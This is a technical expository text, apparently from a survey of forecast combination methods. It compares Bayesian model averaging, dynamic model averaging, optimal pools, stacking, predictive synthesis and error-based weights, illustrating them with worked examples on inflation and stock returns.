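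Raftery and colleagues' simulations show the same effect. They generated 19,058 outcomes from one of their 17 models, keeping its coefficients constant. This true model had the highest weight in only 73 percent of the samples. In the rest, the highest weight usually went to a larger model that contained it. In another simulation, they added a predictor to the true model at sample 12,000. The smaller model had the highest weight in 69 percent of the samples before the change, and the larger one in 65 percent afterwards.

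These errors need not hurt the forecasts much, since models that switch ranks so easily tend to make similar forecasts. A more basic objection is that discounting removes the guarantee that the combination stays within $\ln K$ of the best model. Waxman and colleagues note that DMA behaves much like a sliding window, which uses only the latest observations, and loses many of the statistical properties of BMA. In their 2025 experiments, very low forgetting factors worked well on two data sets that changed sharply, but a method with stronger guarantees did about as well on both. On three other data sets, methods that optimise the combined forecast directly did better than DMA.

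### Drifting coefficients or changing models?

Either forgetting factor can accommodate the same change. If unemployment stops predicting inflation, its coefficient can drift to zero within the larger regression, or the weight can move to a regression without it. The forecast is nearly the same either way. The difference is clearer when two predictors are correlated. Raftery and colleagues point out that dropping one usually makes the other's coefficient jump, which a random walk with small steps cannot reproduce.

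Koop and Korobilis concluded that letting the model change mattered more for inflation than letting the coefficients change, but their results are less clear. The table gives log scores for the GDP deflator when one factor is 0.95 and the other 0.99.

| Method | Faster-changing part | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMS | Models (α = 0.95) | −31.49 | −45.54 | −64.95 |
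| DMS | Coefficients (λ = 0.95) | −46.77 | −59.72 | −73.15 |
| DMA | Models (α = 0.95) | −50.54 | −65.63 | −86.29 |
| DMA | Coefficients (λ = 0.95) | −47.91 | −61.16 | −74.04 |

Their conclusion holds for selection, but for averaging, coefficients that could change faster gave better forecasts at all three horizons. For their other measure of inflation, such coefficients also gave better averaged forecasts at four and eight quarters. A forecaster should therefore be careful about taking a shift in the weights as proof that the economy now follows a different model, because it may only mean that the old model's coefficients could not change fast enough.

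### Computing with thousands of models

Each additional predictor doubles the number of regressions. In 2016, Catania and Nonejad released eDMA, an R package that does the heavy calculations in C++ and spreads them over several processor cores. It was up to 133 times as fast as the older R package dma. It also needs less memory, because it keeps the full set of model probabilities for only two periods at a time.

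The inflation application used 19 optional predictors, which give 524,288 regressions, and 11 values of $\lambda$ for each. An ordinary laptop processor handled all 5.8 million combinations over 202 quarters in about 24 minutes. Each additional predictor doubles the number of regressions, so 30 predictors would take more than a month at that rate, and faster code would only make room for a few more.

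The alternative is to run fewer models. Koop and Korobilis kept past inflation in every regression, which avoids doubling the number of models for each lag. Raftery and colleagues suggest an "Occam's window", in which the program updates only the leading model and those whose weights are not much lower, and periodically checks whether an inactive model should be restored. Onorante and Raftery developed a method of this kind in 2016. Catania and Nonejad object that it assumes the best models change slowly, which is doubtful for financial data.

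## Optimal pools and stacking when none of the models is true

The rules described so far weight each model by its own score. If none of the models is true, a mixture of them may forecast better than any one alone, but these rules do not optimize the mixture. An optimal pool uses the weights that give the combined density the highest log score. Stacking applies the same idea to data without a time order. Some later methods let the weights change over time, and others correct errors that the models share.

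### Why cumulative scores settle on one model

Suppose the outcomes come from a stable process, and let $D_k$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true density to model $k$'s density. Over a long record, model $k$'s average log score approaches the true density's average minus $D_k$. The log odds between two models are the prior log odds plus the sum of their log score differences, so after $T$ periods

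$$\ln\frac{w_{1,T}}{w_{2,T}} \approx \ln\frac{w_{1,0}}{w_{2,0}} + T\,(D_2 - D_1) .$$

If the two divergences differ, the log odds grow in proportion to $T$, and the closer model ends up with nearly all the weight.

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give an example in which the data come from N(3.4, 1) and the eight candidate models are N(1, 1), N(2, 1) and so on up to N(8, 1). The closest model is N(3, 1), with a divergence of 0.4²/2 = 0.08, and the next is N(4, 1), with 0.6²/2 = 0.18. The log odds in favor of N(3, 1) over N(4, 1) grow by 0.10 per observation on average, which gives typical odds of 22,000 to 1 after 100 observations and 485 million to 1 after 200.

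Chance also affects these odds. Each observation $y$ adds $3.5 - y$ to the log odds, so after 100 observations the log odds have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10. In about one in ten samples of that size, N(4, 1) gets more than 95 percent of the two models' combined weight, even though it is the worse of two wrong models.

Concentrating the weight on the leading model is right if that model is true, because no mixture can then have a higher expected log score. Here none of the models is true, and a pool with a weight of about 0.62 on N(3, 1) and 0.38 on N(4, 1) has an expected log score 0.069 higher than that of N(3, 1) alone and only 0.011 lower than that of the true density.

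### Closed, complete and open settings

Statisticians distinguish three relationships between a set of models and the process that generates the data. Yao and colleagues take the definitions from Bernardo and Smith:

- In the closed setting, one of the models is true, but nobody knows which.
- In the complete setting, the forecaster has a true model in mind that is not in the set, but uses the set because its models are easier to compute or explain.
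- In the open setting, the true model is not in the set and the forecaster cannot write it down.

In the closed setting, one of the 16,384 inflation regressions would have generated the data. A central bank would be in the complete setting if its staff fully believed a detailed model of the economy but used small regressions because the detailed model took too long to run. Most economic forecasters are in the open setting.

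Bayesian model averaging (BMA) is designed for the case where one of the candidate models is true. When none of them is, BMA still converges on the model with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the data-generating process, even if that model is poor.

A long record of forecasts can show that the setting is not closed. Geweke and Amisano point out that a true model's lead in log score over its rivals should keep growing. If two models have roughly the same log score after many forecasts, and neither is a special case of the other, then neither is true.

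### How the optimal pool finds its weights

Hall and Mitchell proposed choosing the weights to maximise the log score of the combined density in 2007, and Geweke and Amisano then worked out the properties of the resulting pool. Writing $p_{t,k}$ for model $k$'s predictive likelihood in period $t$, the problem is to maximise

$$f(w) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,p_{t,k}\Bigr),$$

with non-negative weights that sum to one. The logarithm is now outside the weighted sum, so a model earns weight by improving the combination.

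With two models and a weight of $w$ on the first, the second derivative is

$$f''(w) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\frac{p_{t,1}-p_{t,2}}{w\,p_{t,1}+(1-w)\,p_{t,2}}\right]^2 .$$

The second derivative is negative unless the models always give the outcome the same density, so $f$ is concave and has a single peak. With more models $f$ is still concave, and standard software finds the maximum quickly. Geweke and Amisano needed 0.22 seconds for six models and 7,324 forecasts.

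The first-order conditions say what the best weights must satisfy:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p_{t,k}}{\sum_j w_j\,p_{t,j}} \;\begin{cases} = 1 & \text{if } w_k > 0,\\ \le 1 & \text{if } w_k = 0. \end{cases}$$

Each term is the ratio of a model's density to the pool's density at the outcome. If a model's average ratio were above one, giving it more weight would raise the score. The recursive update multiplies ratios of the same kind together over time, which is why its weights approach zero or one.

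In the earlier example with three outcomes, model 1's densities are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.05 and model 2's are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.20. The optimal weight on model 1 is 0.294. The pool's densities are then 0.259, 0.265 and 0.156, and the ratios of model 1's densities to the pool's are 1.55, 1.13 and 0.32, which average one. The pool's total log score is −4.54, compared with −4.61 for model 2, the better single model.

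If the three outcomes are repeated ten times, every average in the first-order conditions stays the same, so the optimal weight on model 1 is still 0.294. Its posterior probability falls from 0.375 to 0.006, because the odds against it are raised to the tenth power. Model 1 is as useful in a mixture as before, even though the extra data make it more certain that model 2 is better.

With two models, the weaker one belongs in the pool if and only if the average ratio of its density to the stronger model's is above one. In the example, the ratios are 2, 1.2 and 0.25, which average 1.15. Their geometric mean is 0.84, so Model 1 has the lower log score, but it enters the pool because it was much better in one period.

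If the stronger model is true, the test excludes its rival in the long run. The ratio's expected value under the true density $q$ is $\int q(y)\,[p_2(y)/q(y)]\,dy = \int p_2(y)\,dy = 1$, so adding the rival cannot raise the expected score.

### A best model with no weight

In a pool of two models, the one with the higher log score always has a positive weight. With three or more, this is no longer guaranteed. Geweke and Amisano give an example with two periods:

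| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density in period 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Density in period 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Total log score | −1.83 | −2.30 | −2.30 |

Model 1 has the best score and, with equal priors, the highest posterior probability, 0.44. But an equal mixture of models 2 and 3 has a density of 0.55 in both periods, for a total log score of −1.20. The ratio of model 1's density to this mixture's is 0.4/0.55 = 0.73 in each period, so model 1 has zero weight in the optimal pool.

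A model's weight depends on which other models are available. Without model 3, the optimal pool would give model 1 a weight of two thirds. A zero weight therefore means only that adding the model to the others in this set does not improve the pool.

### Six models of daily share returns

Geweke and Amisano tested optimal pools on daily S&P 500 returns, with 7,324 forecasts from December 1976 to December 2005. They estimated each model on the previous 1,250 trading days, about five years.

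The simplest of the six models is a normal distribution with constant variance. In the GARCH model, today's variance depends on yesterday's variance and squared shock. EGARCH also lets price falls and rises affect the variance differently, and t-GARCH replaces GARCH's normal shocks with Student t shocks. In the stochastic volatility model, the variance follows its own random path. The last model is a mixture of normal distributions that switches between hidden states.

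| Model | Total log score | Weight in the six-model pool | Pool's loss without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant normal | −10,570.80 | 0 | 0 |
| GARCH | −9,574.41 | 0 | 0 |
| EGARCH | −9,549.41 | 0.319 | 19.47 |
| t-GARCH | −9,317.50 | 0.417 | 15.51 |
| Stochastic volatility | −9,460.93 | 0 | 0 |
| Markov mixture | −9,336.60 | 0.264 | 31.25 |

The t-GARCH model outscored the Markov mixture by 19.1 points, equivalent to odds of about 200 million to 1, and the other models by far more. Weighting the models by cumulative score would have given t-GARCH almost all the weight. But a pool of EGARCH and the Markov mixture scored −9,280.34, 37 points better than t-GARCH, although each scored lower than t-GARCH on its own. The optimal pool of all six models scored −9,264.83, nearly 53 points better than t-GARCH.

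The weights were a poor measure of how much each model contributed. The t-GARCH model had the largest weight, but removing it reduced the pool's performance the least, because the other two could largely replace it. The Markov mixture had the smallest positive weight but was the hardest to replace.

These weights use the whole record, so nobody could have known them in 1976. When Geweke and Amisano recomputed the weights every day from past forecasts only, the pool scored −9,267.82, just 3 points lower. The weights fluctuated sharply in the early years and some were still drifting near the end, but this hardly affected the score because the log score is nearly flat around its peak. Even equal weights on the three useful models scored −9,265.62, although a forecaster would have needed to know which three to choose.

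The pool's gain over t-GARCH was consistent but small for any one forecast. A 53-point gain spread over 7,324 days means the pool's density at the outcome was typically 0.7 percent higher than t-GARCH's.

### Forty-two models in real time

*Improving Asset Price Prediction When All Models are False* (Durham and Geweke, 2014) reports a larger test on the same index, with 42 models and 4,596 trading days from 1992 to March 2010. Six models used daily returns, 18 used price changes within the day, and 18 used the volatility implied by option prices. The table gives total log scores relative to the weakest of the 42.

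| Method | Relative log score |
|---|---|
| Optimal pool, updated daily | 238.38 |
| Equal weights | 231.03 |
| Best single model, chosen in hindsight | 206.89 |
| BMA weights, updated daily | 203.73 |

BMA gave nearly all the weight to one group of models at a time, but the group changed. It favoured the options models in the 1990s, the models of price changes within the day for most of the time from about 2001, and the daily models for a year from late 2007. The optimal pool's weights settled around 2001. By the end, it gave 0.43 to the daily models, 0.41 to the within-day models and 0.17 to the options models.

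BMA finished 3.16 points behind the best single model, within the guaranteed maximum shortfall of ln 42 = 3.74. The guarantee was of little use here because even equal weights beat the best single model by 24 points.

Thirty-five of the 42 models, including the best single model, had a final weight of zero in the optimal pool, while the weakest model had a weight of 0.09. Durham and Geweke compare this with choosing shares for a portfolio, where an investor may hold a share with a low average return because it does well when the others do badly.

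### Stacking and pseudo-BMA

Many data sets have no time order. A survey of households, for example, has no "next" household to forecast. Stacking chooses weights for such data by leaving out one observation at a time. Wolpert introduced it for point forecasts in 1992, and Yao and colleagues extended it to densities. With $y_{-i}$ denoting all the data except observation $i$, they maximise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,p_k(y_i \mid y_{-i})\Bigr).$$

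This is the optimal pool's objective, with leave-one-out densities in place of one-step-ahead ones.

Computing these densities directly requires refitting every model $n$ times. Yao and colleagues instead fit each model once and reweight its posterior draws. To remove the influence of observation $i$, they weight each draw by one divided by the density it assigned to $y_i$. A few draws can have enormous weights, so they smooth the largest weights by fitting a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution to them. If the fitted shape parameter exceeds 0.7, the result may be unreliable, and they refit the model without that observation.

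Pseudo-BMA replaces each model's marginal likelihood with the product of the same leave-one-out densities, as Geisser and Eddy proposed in 1979, and rescales the products to sum to one. Each density conditions on $n-1$ observations, so a vague prior has little effect. But a product of $n$ terms still concentrates the weights on one model as $n$ grows.

A variant, pseudo-BMA+, allows for the chance that a different sample would have favoured another model. It repeatedly draws random weights for the observations and computes pseudo-BMA weights from the reweighted scores, then averages them. In the example with fixed coefficients and 30 outcomes (the three outcomes repeated ten times), model 1 gets a weight of 0.006 under pseudo-BMA, about 0.16 under pseudo-BMA+ and 0.29 under stacking.

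Yao and colleagues compared the methods on simulated regressions with 15 predictors, all of which affected the outcome. When each model contained only one predictor, so that none was true, stacking had the best log scores at almost every sample size from 5 to 200. BMA beat selecting a single model in small samples but lost this advantage as its weights concentrated.

In another experiment, model $k$ contained the first $k$ predictors and the largest model was true, a setting in which BMA should do well. With large samples, almost every other method put its weight on the true model, but BMA did not. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the vague priors, which penalise each extra coefficient heavily, so the result is evidence against default priors more than against posterior weights in the closed setting.

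Duplicate models also don't affect stacking's forecast, because a copy adds no new mixture. Under BMA with equal priors, adding a second copy of N(4, 1) to the eight models above gives that density twice the prior weight of any other. When Yao and colleagues added more copies, with 15 observations, BMA's forecasts got steadily worse, while stacking's stayed the same.

Stacking was unstable when there were very few observations, and the leave-one-out scores were unreliable with fewer than about five observations per parameter. Yao and colleagues recommend stacking in general and pseudo-BMA+ as an approximation that takes less computation. All three sets of weights come from the same posterior draws, so a forecaster can easily compare them. *Bayesian model averaging of risk set probabilities using a geometric representation* (Lawler and Shaby, 2026) makes this comparison for models of extreme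 fire weather.

### Why time series need a different score

Leaving out a single quarter from an inflation series lets the model use the quarters on both sides of it, which makes the missing value easier to predict than a future one. Suppose a series follows $y_t = 0.9\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, with shocks of variance 1. Given both neighbours, the variance of the missing value is 1/(1 + 0.81) = 0.55. The forecast error variance is 1 at one step ahead and 4.6 at ten steps ahead. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) uses 2,000 simulated observations of a similar series to show that leave-one-out scores do not measure forecasting performance.

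The error is more serious if it affects some models more than others. A flexible trend may fill gaps in the data very well and still be useless for forecasting beyond the end of the sample, so leave-one-out scores could give it far too much weight.

Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, replace the score with one that leaves out the future. After a minimum of $L$ observations, they compute

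$$\sum_{i=L}^{N-M}\ln p(y_{i+1},\dots,y_{i+M} \mid y_1,\dots,y_i),$$

where $N$ is the length of the series and $M$ is the number of periods to forecast. With $M = 1$, this is the log score over a hold-out sample, so an optimal pool of one-step-ahead forecasts already has the right objective.

Bürkner and colleagues add a faster calculation for models that need simulation. They fit the model to the first $L$ observations and move forward one period at a time, multiplying each posterior draw's weight by the density of the latest outcome under that draw. When the weights become too uneven, they refit the model and start again from there. This usually takes only a few refits, instead of one for every period.

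### Pools whose weights change

An optimal pool has one fixed set of weights for the whole record. If the best mixture differs between calm periods and recessions, the fixed weights will be a compromise.

Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide, economists who presented their "dynamic prediction pools" on the New York Fed's blog, let the weight drift. They combined two models of the American economy derived from economic theory, one with financial frictions, such as credit that dries up in a crisis, and one without. In their approach, the weight on the first model is $w_t = \Phi(z_t)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable and keeps the weight between zero and one. The hidden variable $z_t$ follows

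$$z_t = (1-\rho)\mu + \rho\,z_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sigma\,\varepsilon_t ,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is a standard normal shock and $\rho$ sets how slowly the weight changes. With $\rho = 1$ the weight is constant. After each outcome, a simulation method called a particle filter updates the distribution of $z_t$.

The dynamic pool changes its weights less than the recursive rule does. With $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, every weight between zero and one is equally likely at the start. In the three-outcome example, the first outcome has densities of 0.40 and 0.20, so the density of each possible weight $w$ is multiplied by $0.20 + 0.20w$. The average weight on model 1 rises from 0.50 to 0.56, compared with 0.67 under the recursive rule. The recursive rule produces a larger change because it calculates the probability that each model is true, and an outcome twice as likely under model 1 doubles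 that model's odds. The dynamic pool instead estimates the proportions of the mixture, and a single outcome provides little information about them.

Dynamic model averaging (DMA) also lets the weights change, but it bases them on each model's own discounted scores. It can therefore still give a large weight to a model that does not improve the combined forecast.

Billio, Casarin, Ravazzolo and van Dijk developed time-varying weights for larger sets of models and for several variables at once. The weights depend on hidden variables that move at random, and can respond to the models' recent forecasting performance. This flexibility requires heavy simulation, so the method suits a handful of models better than thousands of regressions.

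Waggoner and Zha (2012), in *Confronting Model Misspecification in Macroeconomics*, combined a theory-based model of the American economy with a Bayesian vector autoregression and let the weights switch between regimes according to a hidden Markov chain. The combination fitted the data considerably better than either model alone. The theory-based model played an important role only in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

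Waggoner and Zha also estimated the models' coefficients together with the weights, whereas a pool takes each model's density as given. Geweke and Amisano use a simulation to show how joint estimation can help. Each outcome is drawn from N(1, 1) if the previous outcome was positive and from N(−1, 1) if it was negative. One model assumes a constant mean of at least 1, and the other assumes a constant mean of at most −1.

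| Forecast | Expected log score |
|---|---|
| Either model alone | −1.974 |
| Optimal pool | −1.866 |
| Mixture estimated jointly | −1.756 |
| True model | −1.419 |

Each model has a variance of 3 when estimated alone, because it must also cover the outcomes on the other side of zero, and the pool combines these wide densities. Joint estimation lowers both variances to 1, because each model only has to describe its own side. In the long run, a jointly estimated mixture always scores at least as well as the pool.

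A jointly estimated mixture can do worse than stacking in small samples. When Yao and colleagues combined three simple regressions using between 4 and 50 observations, the mixture had lower log scores and took about 30 times as long to run.

### Bayesian predictive synthesis

For some processes, no choice of weights makes a linear pool match the true distribution. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two independent standard normal predictors and an independent error with variance 1. A regression on either predictor alone forecasts that predictor's value, with variance 2. If both predictors equal 2, both regressions and every mixture of them forecast 2, but the correct forecast is 4. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) repeats it.

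Bayesian predictive synthesis removes the limit by treating the models' densities as data about the outcome. Its general form, from work by Genest, Schervish and West, is

$$p(y) = \int \alpha(y \mid x_1,\dots,x_K)\,\prod_{k=1}^{K} h_k(x_k)\;dx_1\cdots dx_K ,$$

where $h_k$ is model $k$'s predictive density. One can read the formula as a recipe: draw a value $x_k$ from each model's density, then use the synthesis function $\alpha$ to turn these values into a density for the outcome. If $\alpha$ picks one of the drawn values at random with fixed probabilities, the result is a linear pool.

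McAlinn and West (2019) made $\alpha$ a regression whose coefficients drift over time:

$$y_t = \theta_{0,t} + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_{k,t}\,x_{k,t} + \nu_t .$$

The intercept can correct a bias that all the models share. The coefficients need not sum to one and can be negative. In the example, a coefficient of 1 on each regression would give the correct forecast of 4. The density would be too wide, however, because each regression's error variance includes the variation due to the other predictor.

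This flexibility explains why synthesis does much better on Bernaciak and Griffin's inflation data. However, the forecaster must estimate the coefficients, possibly from a short record, and the coefficients are harder to interpret than weights.

*Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (Johnson, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to forecasters who skip some rounds. More than 130 have taken part in the European Central Bank's survey, many of them irregularly. Averaging whichever forecasts arrive can make uncertainty appear to fall just because someone with a wide density skipped a round. Johnson and colleagues instead infer the absent forecaster's probable forecast from the forecasts of those who replied. For 16 regular participants over nearly 25 years, this gave more accurate point forecasts and better-calibrated densities than equal weights.

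### Weights that depend on the outcome

One model may describe ordinary inflation well while another describes extreme values better. A pool with fixed weights uses the same mixture for both. Matano and Irie (2026), in *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis*, let each model's weight vary with the value of the outcome, so one model can shape the centre of the density and another the tails.

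Johnson and West proposed weights of this kind in 2025, with each model's weight following a bell-shaped curve that peaks at some value. Matano and Irie found two problems. The heights of the peaks must sum to one across the models, so a model can get full weight in its best region only if the others get no weight anywhere. And when Matano and Irie estimated the widths of the curves from data, they tended to be so large that the weights were almost constant.

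Their alternative scores each model with a linear or quadratic function of the value. Each model's weight is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the models, so the weights can switch sharply from one model to another. The method also allows corrections to each model's location and spread.

They tested the method on two artificial problems. In the "centre and tails" problem, one model had the right shape between −2 and 2 and the other outside that range. In the "left and right" problem, the best model depended on whether the outcome was negative or positive, and both models had the wrong mean and variance. The table gives average log scores on 10,000 new observations.

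| Problem | Observations used for fitting | Optimal pool | Bell-shaped weights | New weights, linear | New weights, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre and tails | 10 | −2.500 | −2.626 | −2.563 | −2.531 |
| Centre and tails | 100 | −2.486 | −2.529 | −2.495 | −2.482 |
| Centre and tails | 1,000 | −2.499 | −2.501 | −2.477 | −2.469 |
| Left and right | 10 | −2.209 | −1.995 | −1.960 | −1.948 |
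| Left and right | 100 | −2.097 | −1.905 | −1.868 | −1.869 |
| Left and right | 1,000 | −2.069 | −1.828 | −1.821 | −1.823 |

When the models had the right shapes, the new weights beat the optimal pool by only 0.03 with 1,000 observations and did worse than the pool with 10 observations. The gains were much larger when the models were biased, but most of that improvement probably came from the corrections to location and spread. The bell-shaped version has these corrections too, and with 1,000 observations it came within 0.01 of the new method even though its weights were nearly constant. Each result comes from a single simulated data set, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

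### The case for posterior weights

Optimal pools perform poorly on very short records. Suppose a forecaster starts the three-outcome example with equal weights and recomputes the optimal pool after each outcome. Model 1 has the higher density at the first outcome, so the pool gives it all the weight, and the second outcome leaves this unchanged. The pool's density at the third outcome is therefore only 0.05. Its densities multiply to 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.0045, compared with 0.008 for the recursive update. The pool's total log score is 0.80 below model 2's, whereas the recursive update's could never be more than ln 2 = 0.69 below.

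Posterior weights also have an advantage when one model is true or nearly so. In the earlier case, where model A is exactly right and model B's mean is off by 0.45 standard deviations, B's posterior probability is typically about 0.00004 after 100 outcomes. The optimal pool still gives B an average weight of roughly 0.08, because B looks useful by chance in about half of all samples. This lowers the expected log score by only about 0.0025 per forecast, so many forecasters accept the loss as protection in case A is wrong. Durham and Geweke concede that BMA is preferable for someone with a strong prior belief that one of the models generated the data, though they consider this belief unreasonable for daily share returns.

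Another defence of posterior weights is that they are probabilities, and so are their sums, such as a predictor's inclusion probability. Pool weights can't be interpreted this way. In the S&P 500 study, t-GARCH's weight of 0.417 was not the probability that t-GARCH was true. Similarly, a predictor that appears only in models with zero weight may still be informative.

Whether BMA fails in the open setting also depends on which models the forecaster includes. A fixed-weight pool is itself a forecasting model, so the set can include many such pools. With two regressions, the forecaster could take the 101 pools with weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and apply the recursive update to them. The posterior probability would then concentrate on the best of these pools, and the combined log score would stay within ln 101 = 4.6 of that pool's score. Over 160 quarters, the difference is at most 0.03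 per quarter. But the number of pools grows quickly with the number of models. Six models need 3,003 pools even in steps of 0.1, and a grid for thousands of regressions is infeasible.

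## Comparison with equal weights and weights based on forecast errors

The oldest ways of weighting forecasts use only past forecast errors, and the simplest, equal weights, uses no data. With a handful of similar models, equal weights are often as good as any estimated weights. Performance-based weights do better when the models differ widely in quality or when there are enough data to estimate the weights well.

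### Weights from squared errors

Let $M_k$ be the mean squared error of model $k$'s past forecasts. Inverse-error weights are

$$w_k = \frac{1/M_k}{\sum_j 1/M_j} ,$$

so a model with half the mean squared error of another gets twice the weight. These weights minimise the variance of the combined error if the models' errors are uncorrelated.

Forecast errors are usually correlated, because every model misses the same shocks. Bates and Granger's optimal weights allow for this. For two unbiased forecasts with error variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{12}$, the weight on the first is

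$$w_1 = \frac{\sigma_2^2-\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\sigma_{12}} .$$

For more than two models, the weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1/(\mathbf 1'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the forecast errors and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones.

Suppose the error variances are 1.0 and 1.1. The first model's weight is 0.52 if the errors are uncorrelated, 0.74 if their correlation is 0.9, and 1.63 if it is 0.98. In the last case the second model's weight is −0.63, because its errors are nearly proportional to the first model's but larger, so subtracting part of its forecast cancels some of the error they share. With two models, the worse one gets a negative weight whenever the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, here 0.95.

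Bates and Granger doubted that forecasters could estimate the correlations well and suggested ignoring them. Wang and colleagues report that two later studies, one by Newbold and Granger and one by Winkler and Makridakis, supported this advice with more series and more forecasts.

### Regressing outcomes on forecasts

Granger and Ramanathan showed in 1984 that a regression can produce the same weights. The forecaster regresses past outcomes on the forecasts $f_{k,t}$ that the models had made for them:

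$$y_t = w_0 + \sum_k w_k f_{k,t} + e_t .$$

Least squares gives the estimated Bates–Granger weights when there is no intercept $w_0$ and the weights must sum to one. Granger and Ramanathan preferred to leave the weights unconstrained and keep the intercept, which can correct a bias that all the models share.

Unconstrained weights also have drawbacks. If they sum to 0.9, the combined forecast's error includes a tenth of the outcome, so a persistent series such as inflation produces persistent errors. The individual weights are also hard to estimate when the forecasts are similar. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison by Chan, Stock and Watson in which least-squares weights did very badly when there were many forecasts. With 16,384 regressions and 160 quarters of data, the least-squares weights are not unique.

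### Weights from AIC and BIC

Information criteria measure how well a model fits its estimation sample and subtract a penalty for its size. If $\hat L$ is the maximised likelihood, $q$ the number of estimated parameters and $n$ the number of observations, then

$$\text{AIC} = -2\ln\hat L + 2q, \qquad \text{BIC} = -2\ln\hat L + q\ln n .$$

Akaike's criterion, AIC, estimates how far a model is from the true density in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and BIC approximates minus twice the log marginal likelihood. Lower values of both are better, and the weights are proportional to $\exp(-\text{AIC}/2)$ or $\exp(-\text{BIC}/2)$. With equal priors, the BIC weights approximate posterior model probabilities in large samples.

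The AIC and BIC penalties can favour different regressions. If an extra predictor raises the maximised log-likelihood by 1.5 in a sample of 160 quarters, the larger regression gets a weight of 0.62 under AIC but 0.26 under BIC.

These weights need no hold-out sample and no prior on the coefficients. But they are based on how well a model fits the data used to estimate it, and a fixed penalty cannot fully correct for a long search through possible predictors. Wang and colleagues cite Kolassa, who combined exponential smoothing forecasts with such weights and got more accurate forecasts than by selecting one model with the same criterion.

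| Method | What it uses | Needs a density? | Negative weights? | Rewards a model for being different? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Only the number of models | No | No | No |
| Inverse squared error | Each model's own errors | No | No | No |
| Bates–Granger | Error variances and covariances | No | Possible | Yes |
| Regression | Past outcomes and forecasts | No | Possible unless restricted | Yes |
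| AIC or BIC | Fit to the estimation sample and model size | Yes, for the likelihood | No | No |
| Predictive likelihood | Each model's density at past outcomes | Yes | No | No |
| Optimal pool | The combined density at past outcomes | Yes | No | Yes |

### The same errors, very different weights

Suppose two models produce normal predictive densities with a variance of one, and their mean squared errors over 40 forecasts are 1.0 and 1.1. Weights proportional to the inverse of mean squared error are 0.52 and 0.48, whereas predictive-likelihood weights, with equal prior weights, are 0.88 and 0.12.

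With equal variances, the difference between two log scores is half the difference between the squared errors. It averages 0.05 per forecast here and totals 2 over 40 forecasts, which gives odds of $e^2$, or 7.4 to 1. If the same averages hold over 400 forecasts, the total is 20 and the odds are 485 million to 1, while the inverse-error weights are still 0.52 and 0.48.

Inverse-error weights depend on average accuracy, which does not change as the record gets longer, whereas predictive-likelihood weights depend on the total difference in log score, which keeps growing.

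A formula that Wang and colleagues attribute to Stock and Watson makes the weights proportional to $M_k^{-h}$, where $M_k$ is model $k$'s mean squared error. Equal weights correspond to $h=0$ and inverse-error weights to $h=1$. If each model's density had a variance equal to its mean squared error, predictive likelihood over $T$ forecasts would correspond to $h=T/2$, which is 20 after 40 forecasts and 200 after 400. Discounting old scores, as dynamic model averaging (DMA) does, keeps $h$ from growing without limit. With $\alpha=0.95$, the first model's weight would settle near 0.73.

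The correlation between the models' errors affects how much the concentration of weight matters for the point forecast. The table gives the expected squared error of each combination if the models' true error variances are 1.0 and 1.1.

| Weights | Weight on the first model | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.787 | 0.997 | 1.039 |
| Inverse error | 0.52 | 0.785 | 0.995 | 1.037 |
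| Predictive likelihood, 40 forecasts | 0.88 | 0.902 | 0.990 | 1.007 |
| Predictive likelihood, 400 forecasts | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Bates–Granger | 0.55, 0.74, 1.63 | 0.785 | 0.985 | 0.983 |

When the models' forecast errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cancels much of the error, and relying on the first model alone raises the squared error by 27 percent. When the correlation is 0.9, averaging cancels little of the error, so the choice of weights hardly matters. Predictive likelihood does well at this correlation after 40 forecasts only because its weight happens to be near the optimum at that point as it rises toward one.

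Predictive-likelihood weights are also noisier than inverse-error weights. At a correlation of 0.9, the log odds after 40 forecasts have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.9. The first model's weight will often be as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.99, and about a quarter of the time the worse model will have the higher weight. Inverse-error weights for the first model would mostly lie between 0.49 and 0.56.

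### The forecast combination puzzle

Optimal weights cannot do worse than equal weights if the forecaster knows the error variances and correlations, but in practice equal weights often do better. Stock and Watson called this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004, after comparing many ways of combining point forecasts. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, the best schemes in their study were often those that adapted least to the data.

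Similar results had accumulated for decades. Wang and colleagues recount that a simple average outperformed the individual methods in Spyros Makridakis's first forecasting competition, which was published in 1982 and covered 1,001 series. In the fourth, which covered 100,000 series, an equal-weight combination ranked third for yearly data.

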